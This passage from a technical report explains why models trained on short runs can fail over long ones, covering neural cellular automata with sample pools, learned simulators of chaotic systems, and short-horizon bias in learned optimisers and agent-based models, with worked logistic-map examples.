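The test for keeping the target was lenient, allowing an error of up to 0.15. Both surviving grow models ended at about 0.05, which for the flower is hardly better than a blank grid. If the step-96 limit of 0.02 also applied at step 4,096, all ten persist models and eight of the ten regenerate models would still pass, but no grow model would. The stricter limit widens the gap between grow and persist, but the lower pass rate of the regenerate models suggests that damage training may somewhat reduce long-run accuracy.

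The repair score measures how much of the error caused by damage later disappears. Zuo and colleagues erased a circular patch at step 96 and waited 80 steps. If damage raises the error from 0.001 to 0.021 and it then falls to 0.004, the model has removed 0.017 of the added 0.020, a score of 85 per cent. A negative score means that the error kept rising after the damage. On average, regenerate models repaired most of the damage and persist models almost none. Part of the −46 per cent for grow models may be drift unrelated to the damage, because the score does not subtract the drift of an undamaged copy over the same 80 steps.

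The experiments used only two images and one architecture, with five training runs for each combination of image and recipe. The difference between grow and the other two recipes is too large to attribute to chance, but its size could change with other targets or networks. The experiments also don't show what happens after step 4,096.

### Why two stability measures missed the survivors

Running every candidate for thousands of steps is slow, so it would be useful to predict the outcome from a measurement at step 96. Zuo and colleagues tried two such measurements.

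*Perturbation growth* compares two copies of the same grid. One copy gets random noise of about 0.001 in every living cell, and both then run for 64 steps with the same update masks. If δ_0 is the distance between the copies at the start and δ_64 the distance at the end,

λ = (1/64) · ln(δ_64 / δ_0)

A positive λ means the copies move apart. λ averaged +0.017 for grow models of the flower, which roughly triples the distance over 64 steps. For persist models it averaged −0.024, which shrinks the distance to about a fifth.

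The measure separates these two recipes on average, and all 17 models with a negative λ kept the target. A positive λ was much less informative, since eight of the 13 models with one lost the target and five kept it. Among the grow models the ranking was backwards, because on each image only the model with the highest λ kept the target.

λ measures whether two copies separate, not whether both are leaving the target, so it can miss an overgrowing pattern whose copies stay close together throughout. It can also give a false alarm, because copies can move apart in their hidden numbers while the picture stays the same, or move apart for 64 steps and then stop.

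The second measurement, the local spectrum, is the set of eigenvalues of a linear map that approximates one update around the state at step 96. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the map scales a disturbance of a particular shape. For a system at rest, an eigenvalue with magnitude above 1 means some small disturbance will grow. All 30 models had such an eigenvalue. The smallest of the 30 leading eigenvalues, 1.020, belonged to the same heart model that had the best score at step 96 and later lost the target. The largest, 1.329, belonged to a regenerate model of the flower whose final error was 0.00005.

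This calculation describes the automaton at a single moment, with every cell updated and the living mask held fixed. The running automaton keeps changing, updates only about half its cells, chosen at random, and recomputes the mask at every step. The random updates alone make a large difference. If a full update multiplies some disturbance by −1.2, updating half the cells multiplies its average by ½ · 1 + ½ · (−1.2) = −0.1, so on average it nearly vanishes. But random updates can't be the whole explanation, because they do not damp a disturbance with a positive real factor above 1, and all ten persist models had at least one of those as well.

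### What the random updates do

Averages can also make random updates look more stabilising than they are. If each step multiplies a number by −1.2 with probability one half and otherwise leaves it unchanged, its average shrinks by a factor of ten per step, as above, but only because positive and negative values cancel out. The number's magnitude never decreases in any single run, and its average square grows by a factor of ½ · 1 + ½ · 1.44 = 1.22 per step. Zuo and colleagues derive the exact condition for a whole grid with a linear rule and independent masks, and check it against simulations of 27 settings. In four of them, a test based on the average alone predicted that disturbances would die out, but they grew.

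In the neural automata, the random mask mattered more for training than for deployment. Zuo and colleagues trained ten more persist models without the mask, so every cell updated at every step. Only three passed the test at step 96, and six of the seven failures ended as an empty grid. All ten models trained with the mask passed, and all ten kept the target for 4,096 steps when the mask was switched off.

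Training did not require random updates either. Two of the failed flower models passed after retraining with every cell updating, at both half and a quarter of the original learning rate. Training can also produce a durable rule and then lose it, as happened in a replay of one failed run. A version saved after 1,053 rounds had an error of only 0.016 at step 4,096, while the final version, after 8,000 rounds, was dead by step 47. This is one run, but it is a reason to save intermediate versions and test them over thousands of steps.

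### Why a pool of short runs can replace a long one

The gradient in the persist recipe never covers more than 96 steps, yet the models last for thousands because the pool changes which states training starts from. Suppose every run of 64 to 96 steps that starts in a set A of good states also ends in A. The next run then starts in A too, and so on indefinitely. Two runs in a row can end at any step from 128 to 192, three at any step from 192 to 288, and the ranges for longer chains overlap. So the pattern is in A at every step from 128 onwards.

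The varying run length matters in this argument because, with runs of exactly 80 steps, the pattern would only have to look right once every 80 steps.

Training from the seed tests only whether the pattern reaches A. The pool also tests whether it stays there, because runs start from many different states that the rule has produced. Early in training these include half-formed and misshapen patterns, so the rule also learns to recover from its own mistakes, which state-distribution shift otherwise prevents. The test is never complete, because the pool is finite and the loss measures only the visible numbers.

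With the settings of Zuo and colleagues, training draws each place in the pool roughly 62 times. If it reset a random one in eight of the drawn states to the seed, a state at the end of a run would be about 640 steps old on average, or eight runs past its last reset. Training instead resets the state with the highest loss, so good patterns probably get older. Few would reach 4,096 steps, but that matters little if the pattern has settled, because its later states then resemble those already in the pool.

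Spitznagel and Keuper tested the pool on a different task, in which an automaton's cells classify photographs into ten categories. Without a pool, accuracy was 44 per cent within the training range of 32 to 64 steps and 8 per cent at step 300, slightly worse than guessing. With a pool, it was 41 per cent within the range and 46 per cent at step 300. Accuracy also depended on architecture. An architecture with a wider field of view, apparently trained without a pool, fell from 73 to 54 per cent, still the best result at step 300.

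They also report that the pool raised the repair score for emoji images from −196 to +59 per cent. Their training procedure damages only states from the pool, so removing the pool also removes the damage training, which makes this comparison weaker evidence of the pool's own effect. Zuo and colleagues varied the two separately, and in their results the repair came almost entirely from the damage training.

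A land-cover study shows how a model trained without a pool can decline gradually. *Multiclass Boundary Refinement with Neural Cellular Automata* (Meira, Giraldi and dos Santos, 2026) uses an automaton to correct the boundaries that an existing model draws between woodland, water, roads and other classes in aerial photographs. Every training run starts from the existing model's map and lasts 32 to 64 steps. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions in a narrow band along the boundaries.

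The automaton raised the score from 46.6 to 49.0, a gain of 2.36 points. The gain peaked between about steps 60 and 72, then fell to 1.96 points at step 96 and 0.60 at step 128. Meira and colleagues attribute the decline to states that training never covered, though they did not train a version with a pool to confirm this. In this application, the developer can stop the automaton at step 64. Stopping early is the easiest remedy when a task has a natural end, but it doesn't help when a pattern has to last.

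### What the patterns settle into

Mordvintsev and colleagues said the pool was meant to turn the target into an attractor, and later researchers often assumed that a successful automaton stops changing. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, tested this assumption on three models of a green gecko, trained with a pool and damage. They updated every cell at every step to simplify the mathematics.

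None of the three models came to rest. In one, the state repeats in a regular cycle. The other two appear to be quasi-periodic, meaning they combine several rhythms that never quite line up, so the state never repeats exactly. The movements are so small that the gecko looks still. Kvalsund and Stovold found no sign of chaos, since small disturbances did not grow over the long run. They could not fully rule out that the two quasi-periodic models were slowing to a standstill, but over 60,000 steps their movements did not tend to get smaller.

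The hidden numbers also take much longer to settle than the picture. In the model they examined, the gecko was complete by step 60, but the full state kept shifting until around step 1,000. It would therefore still have been settling in a test at step 96, which may be another reason why measurements at that point are of so little use for predicting the long run.

After larger damage, the gecko always grew back, but in the two models for which Kvalsund and Stovold show results, some repaired patterns settled into a different motion from the original. In the first model, the new motion was centred 0.6 units from the old, while patterns that returned to the original motion came back to within 0.001. The loss cannot distinguish these motions because they show the same picture. A repaired pattern might therefore respond differently to the next injury, but Kvalsund and Stovold did not test this.

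### What the pool leaves out

The pool contains only states that the rule has produced, including any that the developer has damaged. The persist models of Zuo and colleagues were trained extensively on complete flowers and hearts but never on a heart with a hole in it, and on average they did not repair one. However, Mordvintsev and colleagues found that models trained on circular holes also repaired rectangular ones, and that one lizard model could regrow missing parts without any damage training. Other models trained in the same way behaved quite differently after damage, so a developer can't rely on a model to repair damage it wasn't trained on.

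The pool also doesn't cover changes to the automaton itself. When Zuo and colleagues removed the living masks at step 96, all 30 models stayed within numerical bounds, but two regenerate models that had kept the heart lost it. Resetting the state with the highest loss may leave another gap. The reset makes early training more stable, according to Mordvintsev and colleagues, but it also removes the worst failures from the pool, and these are the states where training the rule to recover matters most.

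A pool also can't correct an objective that rewards short-term gains. In the one-period fishery, catching everything gives the highest score at every stock level, so the rule would still learn to catch everything if some runs started from half-empty lakes. Each run's gradient treats the starting state as given, so a fleet that starts with an empty lake is not penalized for having emptied it. The automaton avoids this problem because every run has to end with the same picture, whatever state it starts from.

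## Learned simulators of chaotic systems

A learned simulator has to imitate a system that keeps changing, whereas every training run of a cellular automaton ended with the same target picture. Developers train the simulator on recordings to predict the next state from the current one, then run it in a closed loop, often to try out rules that would be too slow or too risky to test on the real system.

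In a *chaotic* system, two runs that start almost identically move apart exponentially until they are no longer correlated, although both stay on the same attractor. Turbulent flows and some ecological populations, including certain plankton communities, are chaotic. No model can predict the exact path of such a system for long, but a good one can reproduce its long-run distribution, including how often the population crashes and how far. That may be enough for choosing between rules, because a simulator that gets the distribution right under every candidate rule also gives every rule the right long-run score.

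### How gradients grow with the number of steps

The *logistic map* is a simple model of a population that breeds once per step:

x_{t+1} = r·x_t·(1 − x_t)

Here x_t is the population as a fraction of its maximum and r sets the growth rate. With r = 2.8 the population settles at 0.64. With r = 4 it is chaotic, and a population that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82, 0.59 and so on without ever settling.

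Each step multiplies a tiny change in x_t by r(1 − 2x_t), so T steps multiply it by the product of T such factors. For r = 4 and a start at 0.2, the first three factors are 2.4, −1.12 and −3.37. Their product is 9.1, and after ten steps the product is about 909. The factors have a typical size of 2, so after 50 steps the product is around 2^50, or about 10^15, and a change in the fifteenth decimal place of the starting population can completely alter the forecast for that step.

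The *Lyapunov exponent* λ is the long-run average of the logarithm of the factors' size, so a small error grows roughly like e^(λT). For r = 4, λ is ln 2, or 0.69. For r = 2.8, λ is negative because each factor near the steady level is −0.8, and the product shrinks to about 0.00001 after 50 steps.

Training needs the gradient with respect to r, which contains the same products. A change in r affects every step directly, and each of these effects then passes through all the later steps:

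dx_T/dr = sum over steps s of (direct effect at step s) × (product of the factors after step s)

In the example, this gradient is 0.16 after one step and 5.6 after ten, then roughly doubles with each further step. The population stays between 0 and 1, so the training loss cannot keep rising that steeply as r changes. It must rise and fall over smaller and smaller changes in r as steps are added. With T = 50, the gradient at any one value of r is almost useless for finding better values.

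### The horizon trade-off in forecasting

Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues analyse this problem for neural networks that forecast in a closed loop, assuming that the network already approximates the real system well. For a chaotic system, the gradient grows as e^(λT), and so does the number of peaks and dips in the loss along a line between two parameter settings. For a system that repeats a regular cycle, both grow only in proportion to T, because timing errors build up steadily. A model whose cycle is 1 per cent too long falls another 1 per cent of a cycle behind each time round, so after 50 cycles it peaks when the real system is at its lowest.

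In experiments, gradients grew exponentially for a double pendulum and for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of air convection. They grew linearly for a simple cycle and for a food-web model that is chaotic only over very long periods.

Long horizons therefore make training harder, but short ones make the trained model worse at long forecasts. If one network trains on a short horizon and another on a long one, each has a higher error than the other on the horizon it did not train for. The ratio of the short-trained network's extra error to the long-trained network's grows exponentially with the gap between the horizons in chaotic systems, and linearly in cyclic ones. The theorem covers only pairs of networks that would turn into each other if they swapped training horizons. Its experimental support is also weaker, since the ratio rose in all four systems but varied too much in the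 Lorenz system to confirm the exponential rate.

This trade-off explains why the best training horizon is longer than one step but usually different from the test horizon. The same was true for five-step forecasts on two climate datasets, one of sea-surface temperatures (50 days ahead) and one of simulated atmospheric processes (100 minutes ahead). In the food-web model, more computing time made longer training horizons worthwhile. Developers still have to find the best horizon by trial. An algorithm that adjusted the horizon during training beat fixed horizons for cycles and mildly chaotic systems, but did poorly on more chaotic ones.

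Noise sets an upper limit on useful horizons. If the noise has size σ and the system's states span a range S, forecasts become guesswork after about

(ln S − ln σ) / λ

steps. For the chaotic logistic map with noise of 0.0001, this is about 13 steps. Noise a hundred times smaller would add only seven more.

The trade-off disappears if the developer knows the exact equations, lacks only the parameter values and has noise-free data. In the logistic map, one step from 0.2 to 0.64 is enough to calculate r = 0.64/0.16 = 4, and longer runs would only make the loss rougher. The trade-off remains when the model is imperfect or the measurements are noisy.

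### A model's own states and long gradients

*Unrolling* means training through several consecutive simulated steps instead of one. It could help in two ways. The model meets states that it has produced itself, which reduces state-distribution shift, and the gradient shows how an early output affects later errors. List, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*, separated the two by comparing three kinds of training:

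- One-step training always starts from a recorded state and predicts the next one.
- Unrolling without gradients runs the model for several steps and scores each of them, but treats the input to each step as fixed. This is an extreme form of *truncated gradient*, a gradient computed through only the last few steps of a longer run.
- Unrolling with full gradients runs the same steps and also passes the gradient back through all of them.

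The second kind of training gives the model practice on its own states but no long gradients. Comparing it with the first kind shows how much the practice helps, and comparing it with the third shows how much long gradients help. The second kind also works with existing simulation software, most of which cannot supply gradients.

Most of the tests were *correction* tasks, in which a network repairs the output of a fast but crude numerical solver at every step. List and colleagues trained more than 400 such models on three systems: the flow behind a cylinder, a turbulent flow, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test case. Unrolling without gradients reduced the error by 33 per cent on average compared with one-step training. List and colleagues report that full gradients brought another 15 per cent in one place, and a total improvement of 92 per cent over one-step training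 in another. The two figures would agree if the 15 means percentage points. The total reduction would then be 48 per cent, and the one-step error would be 92 per cent higher than the full-gradient error.

In *prediction* tasks, where the network works without a solver, unrolling without gradients improved accuracy by 41 per cent on average, and using full gradients improved it by a further 30 per cent. But unrolling without gradients occasionally did worse than one-step training in correction models, and it did better than full gradients in small prediction networks.

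Training on very short unrolled runs could also make the models stable for a long time. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the crude solver alone broke down after 14 steps on average. The standard training runs covered only three steps, yet the largest networks trained with full gradients kept the simulation from blowing up for close to 1,000 steps, the longest run tested. This measure only shows that the simulation stayed within bounds, so a simulation that had settled into an unrealistic pattern would also count as a success.

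List and colleagues also varied the training horizon. Without gradients, accuracy improved up to 6 steps and then deteriorated quickly. With full gradients, training worked up to about 18 steps. For comparison, a small error in this system takes about 12 steps to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). They attribute the earlier limit to the number of ignored gradient terms, which grows with the square of the horizon, while the number of terms kept grows only in proportion to it.

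The targets also become misleading as the model's run drifts from the recorded one. Suppose the recorded logistic population goes from 0.64 to 0.92, but the model's run has reached 0.65 instead of 0.64. Training without gradients then uses 0.92 as the target, although the true map takes 0.65 to 0.91. A small discrepancy like this teaches the model to return to the recorded path. After a dozen steps, the two states may be unrelated, and the model learns a jump that the real population would never make.

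Models trained best when they started with one-step predictions and moved to longer runs in stages, because an untrained network can blow up within a few steps. Keeping the crude solver mattered more than having gradients through it. Networks trained to correct the solver without those gradients were on average 13 times as accurate as networks of the same size that predicted everything without a solver.

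### Training on velocities instead of rollouts

In *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, Farenga and Manzoni (2026) question whether a model of a continuously changing system needs rollouts in training. Their first objection is that the average loss over a long rollout can be small even when the model makes large errors. Suppose a disturbed population returns to its normal level, and its distance from that level halves at every step. A bad model predicts that the distance shrinks by only 10 per cent a step. Starting from a distance of 1, the model's squared errors add up to no more than about 3, however long the run, so the average loss over 1,000 steps is only about 0.003. Farenga and Manzoni prove that, in a simple linear system that returns to rest, the average loss of every model whose simulation also returns to rest falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

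In a linear system where disturbances grow, the gradient over a long rollout vanishes if the model's growth rate is below the true one and explodes if it is above. The largest safe training step also shrinks with the square of the horizon.

The second objection is that a network can learn to compensate for errors in the numerical method used in the rollout. Many learned simulators use the *explicit Euler* method, which multiplies the current velocity by the step length Δt and adds the result to the state. For a population that swings steadily up and down about once every 63 steps, explicit Euler makes the swings grow by 0.5 per cent a step, or about 145-fold over 1,000 steps, even with the correct velocities. A network trained through this method learns to cancel the growth by adding artificial damping. If someone later runs the network with a more accurate method, there is no growth to cancel,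 and the damping shrinks the swings by more than 99 per cent over the same period.

*Velocity matching*, the proposed alternative, needs no simulation during training. It draws a straight line between two consecutive recorded states, picks a random point on the line and trains the network f to output the line's slope there:

v_k = (x_{k+1} − x_k) / Δt

loss = |v_k − f(x_k + τ·v_k)|², with τ drawn at random between 0 and Δt

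The random point matters because the slope is the average velocity over the interval. One-step training with explicit Euler assigns that average to the start of the interval, where the true velocity is usually different. For example, a population that grows at a rate equal to its size rises from 1 to 1.105 in 0.1 time units. The slope is 1.052, which is 5 per cent above the true velocity of 1 at the start. Halfway along the line, the true velocity is 1.053, which is within 0.1 per cent of the slope. In general, the difference between the training loss and the ideal loss shrinks in proportion to Δt² for velocity matching and Δt for one-step training.

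Farenga and Manzoni compared velocity matching with one-step training and with rollouts of 5 steps, 10 steps, random lengths up to 20, and lengths that grew from 1 to 50 during training. The tests ran for twice the training period. On three small systems, velocity matching reduced the error by up to a factor of ten. It also had the lowest error on three equations for quantities that vary over space. Longer rollouts helped slightly on one of these, the Fisher–KPP equation, which models a population spreading into new territory, but made training less stable on the other two.

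The results on long-run behaviour are more relevant to this report. With a step of 0.02 in the Lorenz system, the model trained on single steps collapsed to a fixed point, and the one trained on rollouts collapsed in the same way. The model trained by velocity matching reproduced the chaotic attractor. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, models trained on 200 time units of data ran for 800. The one trained by velocity matching stayed chaotic, with realistic statistics, while the one trained on single steps drifted into smoother, more regular patterns. This comparison was only qualitative and did not include models trained on rollouts.

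All the competing methods used explicit Euler, so part of velocity matching's advantage may come from avoiding a crude integrator rather than from avoiding rollouts. The comparison also left out unrolling without gradients, which List and colleagues had found to help. Velocity matching never trains a model on the states it produces itself, since every training point lies on a line between two recorded states. For the two systems that Farenga and Manzoni mapped in detail, the velocity error was smallest near the recorded paths and grew with distance from them.

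The theoretical guarantee is weak over long runs too. It bounds the path error by the velocity error times a factor that grows exponentially with run length. If the learned velocity field can change as fast as the state does (a Lipschitz constant of 1), this factor is about 11,000 over 10 time units. Farenga and Manzoni acknowledge that such bounds may become uninformative, and they leave guarantees about the long-run distribution for future work.

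Velocity matching also needs precise and frequent measurements. If each reading has an error of about 0.01 and readings are 0.01 time units apart, the error in the estimated velocity is about 1.4. A small population changes by whole births and deaths, so it has no velocity to match unless the developer describes it by a smooth average.

### When squared error prefers a flat population

The methods so far all score a model by how closely it follows a recorded path. Over long runs of a chaotic system, this can favour a model that isn't chaotic.

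If the real population follows the logistic map with r = 4, its long-run distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125. A simulator with the correct r but a slightly wrong starting population soon produces values unrelated to the real ones. Its expected squared error is then the sum of the real and simulated variances, 0.25. A simulator with r = 2 settles at 0.5, the real population's mean, so its expected squared error is only the real population's variance, 0.125. No other value of r gives a lower long-run error.

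If the starting population is off by 0.0001, the correct model follows the real population for about a dozen steps. After that, its squared error averages twice that of the flat model, in which the population never booms or crashes. Once training runs last longer than about 25 steps, the flat model has the lower average loss, so training that found the lowest loss would choose it.

The remedy is to compare distributions as well as paths. A common measure is the *optimal transport* cost. Turning one distribution into another means moving probability, and each move counts as the amount moved times the square of the distance. The cost is the smallest possible total, and it doesn't depend on the order of events in time. The table adds a third simulator, which always predicts 1 minus the value the correct map gives. The real distribution is symmetric around 0.5, so this mirrored simulator has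 the same distribution.

| Simulator | Squared error after one step | Squared error in the distant future | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (r = 4) | about 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Flat (r = 2) | 0.09 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Mirrored | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Transport cost rules out the flat model but cannot distinguish the correct model from the mirrored one, which predicts a crash whenever the real population booms. One-step squared error distinguishes them easily. A sensible loss therefore combines short-horizon squared error with a comparison of long-run distributions.

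### Matching the long-run distribution

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors*, train simulators with this kind of combined loss. Their networks, called neural operators, learn to advance whole fields, such as the temperature at every point of a surface. Comparing distributions over entire fields would be very expensive, so the first version of their method reduces each state u to a few summary statistics s(u), chosen by an expert. The full loss has the form

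squared error over a few steps + weight × transport cost between the recorded and simulated values of s

The Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast way to approximate transport costs, makes the second term cheap enough to compute during training.

Jiang and colleagues describe joining simulated values from many short runs, each started from a recorded state, instead of using one long run. This can work because if h steps of the model preserve the correct long-run distribution, so does any number of further steps. The sample pool for cellular automata works for the same reason, with a set of good states in place of the distribution. The argument requires the distribution after h steps to match the correct one exactly, over the whole state. Small mismatches can add up, and summary statistics can miss some of them.

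The second version needs no expert. It uses *contrastive learning*, which trains a separate network to give similar outputs for recordings of the same system and different outputs for recordings of systems with other parameters. The network must therefore learn properties that stay constant over time within each system. The simulator is then trained to reproduce those properties. Jiang and colleagues report that this preserved the long-run statistics nearly as well as the version that uses an expert.

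On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with noisy data, a simulator trained only on squared error sometimes degenerated into patches of stripes. It also did worst at reproducing how energy divides between large and small patterns, while simulators trained with the new losses stayed much closer to the real statistics. The improvement extended to properties that the losses did not include, such as the Lyapunov exponents. In a separate test with the true equation, as Jiang and colleagues added more noise to the starting state and the measurements, squared error rose quickly but the long-run statistics changed only gradually.

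Measurement noise still affects the target. If each measurement of the logistic population has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the recorded values is 0.135 instead of 0.125. If a simulator matches the recorded variance exactly, its population will fluctuate slightly too much.

DySLIM, a method from 2024, compares distributions without choosing summary statistics. It adds a *maximum mean discrepancy* to the loss, which depends on how similar pairs of states are:

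average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are recorded states, y and y′ are simulated ones, and k is a similarity score that falls as the distance between two states grows. If the two distributions are the same, the average similarity between recorded and simulated states equals the average similarity within each group, and the total is zero. The developer must still choose k, though not the statistics to compare, and a score that falls too quickly or too slowly can miss important differences.

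### When a controller changes the distribution

All these losses need a sample of the long-run distribution, which may take a long time to collect. If the population crashes on average once in 10,000 steps, a recording of 1,000 steps has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no crash. A simulator that matched such a recording perfectly would have no crashes either. Jiang and colleagues also assume that every recording comes from a system already on its attractor, which excludes a population still recovering from a disaster.

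A controller causes a more basic problem, because it changes the distribution. Suppose a fleet starts to catch a fixed fraction h of the chaotic logistic population after each round of growth:

x_{t+1} = (1 − h)·4x_t·(1 − x_t)

This is the logistic map with r = 4(1 − h). A catch of 30 per cent (h = 0.3) lowers r to 2.8, and the chaotic population settles at 0.64. A simulator that correctly predicts this level has a transport cost of 0.145 when measured against the unfished population's distribution, more than the flat model in the table. A developer who trained on recordings from before fishing began and kept the distribution term for the fished population would therefore penalise the correct prediction.

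One remedy is to record the system under several catch rates, give the rate to the simulator as an input and match the distribution at each rate separately. Jiang and colleagues train on systems whose parameters differ between recordings but stay fixed within each one. The behaviour at rates between the recorded ones can be difficult to infer. For example, the population is chaotic at zero catch and steady at 30 per cent, but at 20 per cent it alternates between 0.51 and 0.80.

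The population's growth from one step to the next is easier to carry over. In this example it follows 4x(1 − x) whatever the fleet does, so a simulator that has learned it accurately at every population level will produce the right long-run distribution under any catch rate. The unfished population provides the data for this because it happens to visit every level. If a population stayed near one level before the controller was introduced, the developer would have to disturb it deliberately, or add recordings from elsewhere, before using the simulator to choose a rule.

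## Agent-based models and learned optimisers

Even with an exact simulator, developers usually have to use segments of a few dozen or a few hundred steps to work out how a parameter affects a run of thousands. Researchers working on agent-based models and learned optimisers have studied this problem closely. An *agent-based model* simulates many individuals, such as traders in a market or people in an epidemic, who each follow simple rules. A *learned optimiser* is a small neural network that trains other neural networks by choosing how to change their weights at each step. Each run used to train a learned optimiser includes training another network, so developers keep these runs much shorter than the ones they want the optimiser to handle later.

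### Why short runs select small steps

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The *learning rate* α sets the step size. Each step uses a random batch of data, so its direction is noisy. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that tuning α on short runs makes it far too small, an effect they named *short-horizon bias*.

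Their explanation uses a bowl-shaped loss that curves by different amounts in different directions. At every step, the optimiser observes the bowl with its lowest point shifted at random. Let h be the curvature in one direction, σ² the variance of the shift, and a the expected squared distance from the true minimum. Without momentum, one step changes a to

(1 − αh)²·a + (αhσ)²

The first term is progress towards the minimum, and the second is noise that the step adds. The loss exceeds its minimum by the sum of ½·h·a over the directions.

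A small example with two directions shows the conflict. The steep direction has h = 1 and σ² = 1, and the shallow one has h = 0.01, no noise and a = 100. The learning rate has been 0.5 for long enough that progress and noise balance in the steep direction, at a = 1/3. The loss is 0.67, with 0.17 from the steep direction and 0.50 from the shallow one. The table compares keeping the learning rate with cutting it to a tenth.

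| Further steps | Loss if α stays at 0.5 | Loss if α drops to 0.05 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Cutting the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.05 removes most of the noise in the steep direction within a few dozen steps, but it makes progress in the shallow direction ten times slower. A tuner that scores 20 steps therefore chooses the cut. Over 1,000 steps, keeping the rate at 0.5 for the first 950 and using 0.05 for the last 50 works much better, giving a loss of 0.014. Like emptying the lake in the fishery, cutting the learning rate helps at the end of a run but does damage in the middle.

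The bias needs both noise and unequal curvature. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a single direction and no momentum, choosing the best α one step at a time is optimal for a run of any length, because a smaller a now always leads to a smaller a later. Without noise, choosing both α and the momentum one step at a time is also optimal.

With 1,000 directions and 250 steps, a schedule tuned for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for settings chosen at each step to minimise the loss at the next. The tuned schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it. Wu and colleagues had to cap the rate because otherwise the loss grew enormously during training, which would be unstable in a real network.

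They then tuned the starting learning rate and its rate of decay for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The decay exponent chosen at 100 steps was more than a hundred times the one chosen at 20,000. After 20,000 steps of training, the loss was more than a thousand times as high with the 100-step schedule as with the 20,000-step schedule. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

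The tuner appeared to find the best settings for each short horizon, so its poor results, unlike the simulated bricklayer's, did not come from a poor search. In early trials, a weaker tuner sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well, so improving the search would have made the results worse. Removing noise from the tuning runs didn't work either. When Wu and colleagues reused one batch of data for all five steps of a lookahead, the tuner chose learning rates so large that training became unstable.

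### The gradient horizon

In an agent-based model, a parameter affects today's state directly and also through earlier states. If θ is the parameter and x_t the state at step t, then

dx_t/dθ = direct effect of θ on x_t + sum over k = 1 to H of (effect of x_{t−k} on x_t) × dx_{t−k}/dθ

The *gradient horizon* H is the largest number of steps that a direct link between states can span and still be included in the gradient calculation. With H = 0, the calculation treats every earlier state as a constant, as unrolling without gradients does for learned simulators. With H = 1, effects can still travel across many steps, one step at a time. Changing H does not change the simulation itself.

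In *Some challenges of calibrating differentiable agent-based models*, Quera-Bofarull, Dyer and colleagues (2023) tested this on the Brock and Hommes model of an asset market. Traders choose among four strategies, each with its own bias and its own tendency to follow price trends, and strategies that have recently done well attract more traders. The task was to recover four of the strategies' parameters from 100 steps of simulated prices. The loss was the maximum mean discrepancy between real and simulated returns.

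With the full gradient, training was slow and did no better than a method that uses no derivatives of the simulator. Shortening the gradient horizon H helped greatly, and H = 0 worked best, with a loss close to zero. The likely reason is a trade-off between bias and variance. Ignoring some of the links makes the average gradient wrong, but removes terms that can grow exponentially and vary widely between runs. Across horizons of 0, 1, 2 and 100, the spread of the gradient estimates increased with H, while their average stayed reasonably close to the correct value.

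This is one experiment with artificial data, and Quera-Bofarull and colleagues say that further work must establish how widely the technique applies. It can fail badly in a case like the fishery. With H = 0, the gradient of the catch f·x_t with respect to f is x_t, which is never negative, so training would raise f until the fleet took everything. This would happen even if every training run lasted 1,000 periods and included the collapse, because the gradient would not connect the collapse to the fishing. The ignored links are probably less important in the market, where the parameters act directly on the price at every step and the aim is to reproduce data rather than to trade present gains against future losses.

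Developers also truncate gradients to save memory, because the usual method, reverse-mode differentiation, works backwards through a stored copy of the run. For an epidemic model of the 53 million people in England, storing 300 steps would take 5 terabytes. Forward-mode differentiation computes the derivatives during the simulation and needs 18 gigabytes, regardless of the number of steps. Its computing time grows with the number of parameters, so it suits an epidemic model with 11 parameters but not a neural network with thousands. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues combined the two, using forward mode for a simulation of London's 8.1 million people and reverse mode for the neural network that proposed parameter values. This removes the memory limit but does not change the variance.

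### Gradients through chance events

Many events in agent-based models either happen or don't. For example, a person catches an infection with probability p. A tiny increase in p usually changes nothing in a given run, but in rare runs one more person falls ill and may infect others. An ordinary derivative misses this effect because it is zero in almost every run.

The common solution is to keep discrete events in the simulation but use a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The simplest version, the straight-through estimator, differentiates as if a person with a 30 per cent chance of infection were 0.3 infected. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) checked such approximations against finite differences, calculated by running the model with slightly higher and lower parameter values and comparing the results.

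A random walk illustrates how a small bias builds up. The walker moves up with probability p and down otherwise, so the derivative of its expected position after t steps with respect to p is 2t. A heavily smoothed approximation gave similar estimates of this derivative in every run, but their average drifted further from 2t as the walk went on. With little smoothing, the average was nearly right, but single estimates varied enormously.

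In a simulated epidemic among 2,000 people, the accuracy of the gradient estimates depended on who could infect whom. When everyone could infect everyone else, all four estimators agreed closely with the finite differences. Chance differences between individuals average out in such a population, so treating people as partly infected introduces little error. When each person had about ten contacts, the straight-through gradients were wrong by orders of magnitude. Another common approximation, Gumbel-softmax, gave gradients that shrank towards zero, and a third gave gradients that drifted away from the correct values after about ten steps.

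Only an unbiased estimator, which accounts directly for the rare events that change, stayed accurate throughout. If p rises by a tiny amount ε, a person who escaped infection becomes infected with probability ε/(1−p). The estimator therefore gives the alternative in which that person is infected a weight of 1/(1−p) and follows its consequences through the rest of the simulation. Following every alternative would be impossible, so it keeps one at random, with chances in proportion to the weights. The estimates are noisy, so Quera-Bofarull and colleagues averaged ten for each gradient, which took ten times as much computation as the simpler methods.

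A gradient computed over the whole run is not necessarily more accurate than a truncated one. If the derivative of each step is slightly wrong, the errors accumulate, much as errors do in a learned simulator.

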